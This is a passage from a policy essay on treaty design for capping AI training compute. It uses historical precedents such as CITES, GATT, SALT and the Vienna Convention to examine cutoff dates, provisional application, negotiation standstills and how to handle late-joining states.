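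In a 2007 *Nature* paper, Philippe Rivalan and colleagues studied legal imports of species while CITES was moving them from regulated trade to a ban. *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007), a summary of their work, reports that the ban generally starts 240 to 420 days after a country submits the proposal, and that trade spikes in the meantime. Kleinmann's tortoise, a small species from the eastern Mediterranean, is an extreme case. According to The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?*, traders sold about 2,800 of them, equal to half the estimated adult population, in 1994, the year before the ban.

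Traders may also expect to earn more from their stock after a ban. In South Korea, the price of rhino horn rose by 400 percent in the two years after CITES banned the trade, according to an Associated Press report in ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*. An exempt AI model would similarly be worth more once nobody could legally train a rival.

Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union questioned the finding, telling the Associated Press that repeated proposals about elephants since 1989 hadn't set off a similar response. But she was talking about illegal trade, and Rivalan's figures concern legal imports. A more serious problem is that countries propose bans partly because trade in a species is growing, so trade might have kept rising that year without any proposal.

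Eyal Frank, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed that there was a spike. In the abstract of his seminar in EPIC's *Eyal Frank, UChicago* (2018), he reports "little evidence for an increase in trade prior to the ban". He thinks earlier papers went wrong by not accounting for countries that joined CITES over time. When a country joins, it begins reporting its trade, so the recorded total can rise even if nobody is buying more animals.

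A larger study by the economists Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams found a spike for reptiles but not for mammals. *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals but hurt reptiles* (Clark, 2022) describes the study, which compared all 41 mammal and 20 reptile species that received bans between 1979 and 2018 with thousands that didn't. Relative to species without a ban, mammals became up to 17 percent less likely to be endangered or worse after a ban, while reptiles became up to 42.6 percent more likely.

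Mialon and his colleagues suggest that reptiles are often easier to catch and lighter to ship, so traders can respond within the year. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a high extra cost of hurrying (c) deters a rush. Frank could also be partly right, since a spike in reptiles alone could disappear in an average over all species. But the reptile result is based on 20 species, and the researchers had no data on other conservation measures that might have differed between the groups. In an undergraduate thesis, *Detecting Trade Spikes Prior to Cites Listings in Reptile Species*, Hugo (2025) also found a spike but says that more work is needed to show that the bans caused it.

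CITES members delayed new controls on some timber species by about two years. *CITES COP19 Decisions and listings come into force*, by the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC, warned that the delay could encourage over-harvesting and stockpiling, but didn't measure whether either had happened.

Quotas, which limit trade without banning it, have a similar history. *International wildlife trade quotas are characterized by high compliance and coverage* examined 69 national quotas with at least five years of records on either side. On average, trade rose steadily until the quota began, then levelled off without falling. A rush to trade before the quota would produce this pattern, but so would governments setting quotas for whatever was growing fastest. Governments also tended to set quotas well above the earlier volume of trade.

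### How much the date mattered

| Case | Public calendar | Cutoff | What people did | Evidence of a rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | First US draft 1965, signature 1968, in force 1970 | 1 January 1967 | No new country tested from 1965 to 1973 | None, but few countries could have tested |
| Montreal Protocol | Formal talks December 1986, adoption September 1987, in force 1989 | Output in 1986 | CFC output rose, and rose again in 1987 | Little |
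| Washington conference | Invitations summer 1921, talks November 1921, signature February 1922 | Roughly the opening of the talks | Japan commissioned the *Mutsu* 19 days before | Weak, the last weeks of work at most |
| SALT I | Talks November 1969, signature May 1972, in force October 1972 | 26 May and 1 July 1972 | The Soviet build-up continued | Weak, as it began before the talks |
| Test ban | Talks January 1994, signature September 1996, never in force | None stated; the two states stopped before signature | France and China tested six times each | Strong for France, weaker for China |
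| Kigali, China | Adoption October 2016, in force January 2019 | Average for 2020–22 | HFC use grew, and the government froze capacity | Plausible but unproven |
| CITES | 240–420 days from proposal to ban | The day the ban starts | Legal trade in reptiles spiked | Moderate for reptiles, little for mammals |

A long public negotiation doesn't seem to cause a rush on its own. The NPT took longer to negotiate than any CITES listing, and no new country hurried to test a nuclear weapon. The evidence of rushing is strongest where people knew roughly when the cutoff would fall and could act before it, as French officials and reptile traders could. The record fits the argument for a past date but is only a weak test of it, since building a first bomb or a new CFC plant within a few months would have been difficult under any cutoff.

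The list also overrepresents successes, since every treaty on it except the test ban entered into force, and a rush to beat the cutoff may be one reason why others failed. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, but the negotiations have never properly begun. Pakistan, which has blocked them for many years, objects that such a ban would lock in India's larger stocks, and it has meanwhile started up four reactors that make plutonium. Its rivalry with India might have led it to build them anyway. But if the prospect of a cutoff played any part, Pakistan both expanded its production ahead of the treaty and prevented the treaty from being negotiated.

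The wildlife studies have a similar gap, because they follow only species that CITES went on to ban. Traders may also have rushed to buy species that were proposed for a ban but never banned, and the studies would miss those purchases. This matters for a compute cap because developers have to act before they know whether governments will agree to one.

Of these cases, the reptile trade is closest in speed to training an AI model under a low cap. The *Mutsu* took more than three years to build, and the silo cutoff in SALT I came five weeks after signature, too soon for a superpower to change its position much. But in five weeks, 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 times the cap that MIRI proposes. Negotiators who allowed the same five weeks would give developers time to train a very large model.

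HFC production is a better comparison than missile silos for how much of AI training outsiders can see. In 1972 satellites could count silos, and each side had promised not to hide them deliberately. Satellites can also photograph a chemical plant or a data centre, but a photograph doesn't show how much gas the plant made last month or whether the chips were training a model or running one. Checking either depends heavily on the owner's records.

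It is more encouraging that only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the largest models, whereas CITES has to influence traders in more than 180 countries. When two governments can identify every company able to rush out a model before the cutoff, they can give those companies direct orders, as China did when it froze HFC capacity. China acted after two thirds of the baseline period had passed, but for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an order would have to reach developers within hours of the announcement.

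## Binding states before the treaty is in force

A cutoff date can remove the reward for training early, but it doesn't forbid training. To stop large training runs during the negotiations, governments have to promise one another to hold back before the treaty binds them. International law allows such promises, but without them it does little to prevent these runs.

### Three articles of the Vienna Convention

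The default rules are in the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts much of the text as customary law. Model C from the invented calendar is a good test of these rules because its developer trains it above the cap between July and December of year 3, when its government has signed the compute cap treaty but not ratified it.

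Under Article 28, a treaty normally places no duty on a state "in relation to any act or fact which took place" before the treaty entered into force for that state. The government therefore doesn't break the treaty by letting the developer train model C. But the article exempts only past acts and situations that have ended. Model C still exists in July of year 5, when the cap begins to apply, so the treaty can regulate its use from then on.

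A cutoff in the text doesn't have to make anything unlawful retroactively. Suppose the treaty forbids running a model above the cap from July of year 5 unless its training ended by 1 March of year 2. Training model C in year 3 remains lawful, and only running it from that July onward is a breach. The German judges made a similar distinction for taxes.

Article 28 does not apply if "a different intention appears from the treaty", so negotiators could go further and make the earlier training itself a breach. They would gain little, since the model would already exist, and a government would be unlikely to ratify a treaty that immediately put it in breach.

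Article 18 obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty. Training Model C takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at least 50 existing models already exceed the cap, so one more would probably not defeat the treaty's purpose. A training run a thousand times larger might, if it produced the kind of system the treaty was meant to prevent. Nobody can say at what point between the two a run would breach Article 18, and no court has automatic power to decide.

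A late cutoff makes Article 18 weaker still. If the text exempts every model finished before entry into force, the government can argue that the other signatories expected such training and accepted it. An earlier cutoff removes this argument.

The article also concerns acts by states, but most large developers are private companies, and a government that merely fails to stop a company may not have committed an "act". A government can also end its duty by making clear that it won't join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The duty doesn't exist before signature, so in the example it doesn't cover the nine months between the draft and the signing.

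Article 25 lets states agree that a treaty, or part of one, is "applied provisionally pending its entry into force". If the governments agree to apply the training ban provisionally from December of year 2, model C's government would break a binding obligation by allowing the run in July of year 3.

By default, a state can stop applying a treaty provisionally as soon as it tells the others that it doesn't intend to join. Negotiators can instead require notice, such as 60 days, during which the ban would still bind the departing state. Without that requirement, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 60 days, 200 times MIRI's cap.

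### Provisional application in practice

States have applied some treaties provisionally for far longer than they planned. In October 1947, eight governments agreed to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which limited trade barriers, from January 1948. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, they expected a permanent trade charter to replace it soon. The charter never took effect, and GATT's members went on applying the agreement provisionally until the WTO replaced it in 1995. Any of them could have left on 60 days' notice.

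The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, shows how much a state can owe under a treaty it never ratifies. Its signatories agreed to apply it provisionally as far as this was "not inconsistent with" their constitutions, laws or regulations. They could opt out of provisional application when they signed, but Russia, which signed in December 1994, didn't.

From 2003 the Russian authorities sent the oil company Yukos enormous tax bills and then sold off its main assets. Its majority shareholders began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2005. Russia replied that it had never ratified the treaty, and that Russian law didn't allow arbitrators to decide such disputes. The arbitrators held in 2009 that the treaty's exception for national law applied only if Russian law ruled out provisional application altogether, which it didn't. In 2014 they awarded the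 shareholders about $50 billion.

Russia had announced in August 2009 that it wouldn't join the treaty. That ended provisional application two months later, but the treaty went on protecting existing investments for another 20 years.

Dutch courts then considered the exception for national law, because the arbitrators had sat in The Hague. A court annulled the awards in 2016, ruling that Russia had to apply only the treaty provisions that agreed with Russian law. An appeal court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, more than 20 years after the authorities had auctioned off Yukos's largest subsidiary, but Russia hasn't paid the awards.

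A developer can exceed a compute cap in seven hours, so the rule's meaning must be clear at the time, whereas a shareholder can still be compensated with money 20 years later. A compute treaty should therefore name the articles that apply provisionally and leave out any general exception for national law. Instead, each government could certify when it signs that its laws already let it enforce those articles. Some governments would then refuse provisional application, especially after seeing what it cost Russia, but the others would know who was bound.

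A narrow, short-term commitment is easier to obtain. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the treaty provisionally for the month before it became binding on Syria.

### Freezes during negotiations

Governments can also agree to a standstill, a promise not to make the situation worse while they negotiate. They can do this on the first day of talks, before there is any text to apply provisionally.

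In September 1986 trade ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, to launch a new round of GATT negotiations. GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986) contains a standstill that began at once and lasted until the formal end of the talks. Governments promised not to introduce trade restrictions that broke GATT rules, and to use permitted restrictions only as far as necessary. They also promised not to take trade measures "in such a manner as to improve" their negotiating positions. Without that promise, a country could have put up a new barrier in order to trade it away later.

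A government in talks on a compute cap could do the same by letting its developers train extra models and then offering to retire them. Its motive would be hard to prove, since the developers would have commercial reasons too. In another part of the declaration, ministers agreed to remove existing measures that broke GATT rules, which they called rollback, without asking for concessions in return. AI negotiators could likewise avoid the need to prove motive by agreeing that nobody gets credit for retiring a model trained after the talks began.

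Governments only partly kept the promises. Raghavan's *Standstill Violations Could Hurt Uruguay Round Negotiations* (1987) reported that the body monitoring the standstill discussed six formal complaints of violations at its first meeting in June 1987. Members also used its meetings to warn one another about measures that weren't yet law. GATT's *Surveillance Body Meeting on 21 June 1988* (1988) records that Canada had been worried about a European plan to change import levies on buckwheat, millet and canary seed, but understood that the Europeans had dropped it. The minutes don't give the reason. The American delegate, answering complaints about "Buy America" bills, said his government opposed them but had limited influence over Congress.

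The rollback promise went worse. *Rollback Commitment Has Been a Failure* (Raghavan, 1988) reports that after 21 months no government had committed to removing a single measure, and that a GATT spokesman conceded that rollback "has been a failure". At the mid-term review, GATT ministers called for the withdrawal of all measures that violated the standstill, so some violations had evidently lasted. The ministers had planned to finish within four years but didn't sign the results until April 1994.

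The results were weak partly because the standstill was only a political promise. SUNS (1986), a news service on trade talks, reported that ten developing countries had wanted a formal protocol, and that the agreed text left out many "grey area" measures, which GATT neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Still, governments seem to have found it easier to refrain from new restrictions than to remove old ones. If AI developers and their governments behave similarly, a halt to new training will be easier to get than the withdrawal of a model that people already use.

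A standstill on mineral activity in Antarctica outlasted the treaty it was meant to prepare for. Geophysical companies had asked about prospecting in the surrounding ocean, and in 1977 the countries that manage the continent urged "their nationals and other States to refrain from all exploration and exploitation" of its minerals while they worked towards agreed rules. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, an introduction to those rules, dates the resulting convention to June 1988, after six years of negotiation. The convention would have allowed mining under conditions, but it needed every country with a territorial claim to join, and by 1989 it was clear that some wouldn't. No state ever ratified it, and a later protocol banned all mineral activity except scientific research.

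No country has mined Antarctica, but this is a weak test of the promise not to, because drilling through ice in such a remote place would probably have lost money anyway. A developer with 100,000 idle chips would be much more tempted to break a similar promise.

The countries also had to separate prospecting from geology, which sometimes used nearly the same methods. They relied on the Antarctic Treaty's requirements that governments give advance notice of their scientists' expeditions and that the findings be freely available. A developer could similarly describe a run above the cap as safety research, and advance notice would help inspectors judge the claim. Free publication would work less well for AI. It removed the private advantage of a geological survey, but publishing a powerful model's weights would spread what the cap restricts.

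### Countries that join late

A treaty may gain members for decades. Its cutoff can be one date for all countries or a separate date for each country that joins, and GATT used both approaches.

Under the protocol that brought the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) into provisional effect, GATT's rules on domestic measures, such as import quotas and taxes that favoured local goods, applied only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Members could therefore keep older laws that broke those rules. Brazil, for example, kept the taxes on foreign goods that a 1945 law required. Governments could sign the protocol until 30 June 1948, but it didn't specify whether a law had to exist on the protocol's date or on the day each government signed. In August 1949 the chairman of the members' meeting ruled that the protocol's date, 30 October 1947, counted for all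 of them, so a government that signed in June 1948 got no exemption for laws it had passed in between.

The members chose separate dates for countries that joined in later rounds. A working party in 1949 considered keeping the 1947 date but thought it "might in fact be a considerable obstacle to accession", according to WTO records. A new member might have had to repeal laws it passed before its own negotiations ended, which the original members hadn't had to do. West Germany could therefore keep laws that existed on 21 April 1951, three and a half years after the original date.

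GATT panels applied the exemption only to laws that left a government no choice. Norway lost a dispute over apples and pears in 1989 because its 1934 act allowed the king to restrict imports but didn't require him to. Members gave up these exemptions when they founded the WTO, and the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) omits the clauses that had allowed them.

A compute treaty could adopt the test of having no choice and let a late joiner keep only models whose weights are already public, since its government can't recall those. But developers would then publish the weights of their best models shortly before their country joined.

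A larger fault of separate dates is that a country can get more exempt models by staying out of the treaty. In an example with invented figures, country F has no model above the cap but could train one now. The model would earn $2 billion over the next year and another $4 billion after that. Membership is worth $3 billion a year to F, mostly because members will sell it AI chips.

| If F waits a year before joining | Separate cutoff on the day F joins | One worldwide cutoff, already past |
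|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the new model before F joins | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Earnings from it after F joins | $4 billion | $0 |
| Benefits of membership lost | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Gain from waiting | $3 billion | −$1 billion |

If each country has its own cutoff date, country F waits to join, and a year later it can make the same calculation with a newer model. Under a single worldwide cutoff, it joins now. Separate dates would also give developers in member countries a reason to set up subsidiaries in F and train models there.

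But if F stays out anyway, the worldwide date becomes an obstacle to its joining later. Suppose that after three years F has several models above the cap, which together earn $4 billion a year. It would have to switch them off if it joined, so it gains $1 billion by staying out for another year. The members of GATT had the same worry in 1949.

One remedy is to let late joiners phase out such models by a fixed calendar date. If every country that joins before the end of year 8 may run its non-exempt models until then, F earns as much inside the treaty as outside and also gets the benefits of membership. Because the end date is the same for everyone, F can't extend the phase-out by joining later. It would still have some reason to train new models before joining, but it could run them only until that date.

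Members can also put pressure on countries that stay out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. This also matters for keeping members in the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely reason for leaving such a treaty would be an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre.

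Negotiators have to specify whether the cutoff is the date the treaty first enters into force, the date it enters into force for each state, or a calendar date. The MIRI draft treats models differently if developers created them "before this Agreement entered into force". Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force for a late joiner on the day that state consents to be bound, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that joins late could therefore argue that its own date counts. The draft's wording doesn't rule out this reading, but a calendar date would.

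A worldwide date is also harsh on countries that have no AI industry yet, because they will never own an exempt model. They may see the treaty as a permanent privilege for whoever came first, as India saw the NPT. Members could offer them access to exempt models on ordinary commercial terms, which would cost little and wouldn't add any models above the cap.

### A possible sequence for the United States and China

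The two governments have so far agreed only to talk about AI. If they decided on a cap, they could act in this order, using the invented calendar:

1. On 1 March of year 2, the presidents jointly announce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a cutoff no later than that day, and publish the draft clause.
2. The same day, each government orders its developers to halt training above the cap, or at least to report it.
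3. Developers register their existing models.
4. In October the negotiators adopt a text with the announced cutoff. In December the governments sign it and begin to apply the training ban provisionally.

The announcement is only a political promise, so neither president needs a legislature's consent to make it, and a later president can drop it. The two sides might also never make it if they disagree about a cutoff date that would exempt more of one country's models than the other's.

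The orders are harder, at least in America. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to stop private companies from doing something lawful. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because he had neither. A president might invoke emergency powers over trade, but these deal with foreign threats and would be an uncertain basis for halting an American company's work inside the United States. An order to report large runs has a better precedent. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports of training above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a later president can easily revoke such an order, as President Trump did in January 2025.

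China's ministries can act faster, as they did when they froze HFC capacity. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether the ministries enforced an order, particularly against military laboratories.

If an American judge suspended the halt after a month, China would probably let its own developers resume. The announcement should therefore state that the cutoff stands even if the halt ends. Developers could then train again, but they would know the new models wouldn't be exempt. The two governments could also ask companies to stop voluntarily until Congress passes a law, although a company that expected to fall behind would have the least reason to agree.

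The register needs less legal authority than a halt, and China already requires many providers to file their public AI services with its internet regulator. Developers could file a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, without handing over the model itself. Inspectors could later compare that fingerprint with one taken from the model in use to see whether the developer had trained it further.

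If developers had 30 days to file, a company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP after the announcement and register the result as an existing model. Developers should therefore file the fingerprints within a day and the supporting records within a month. A developer might still file dozens of unfinished versions or conceal a model. A concealed model would not be exempt, so the developer would have to use it in secret.

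An American president can bind the country through a treaty, which needs the Senate's consent, or through an executive agreement, which doesn't. The United States accepted GATT's provisional application by executive agreement, but the protocol left conflicting American laws in place. The president could enforce a compute cap accepted this way only under existing laws.

Congress would have to pass a statute before the president agreed to apply the ban provisionally. If he agreed first and the bill failed, the United States would be in breach, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state can't use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Congress passed it after the Senate had consented to that treaty. Developers of models that missed the cutoff might also demand compensation under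 the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it is unlikely to defy the leadership.

Negotiators could still move the date before October. If the reporting orders remain in force, each government will at least have a list of its own developers' runs since March, and the two could exchange these lists before discussing any change. Both would then know which models a proposal to move the cutoff to June would exempt.
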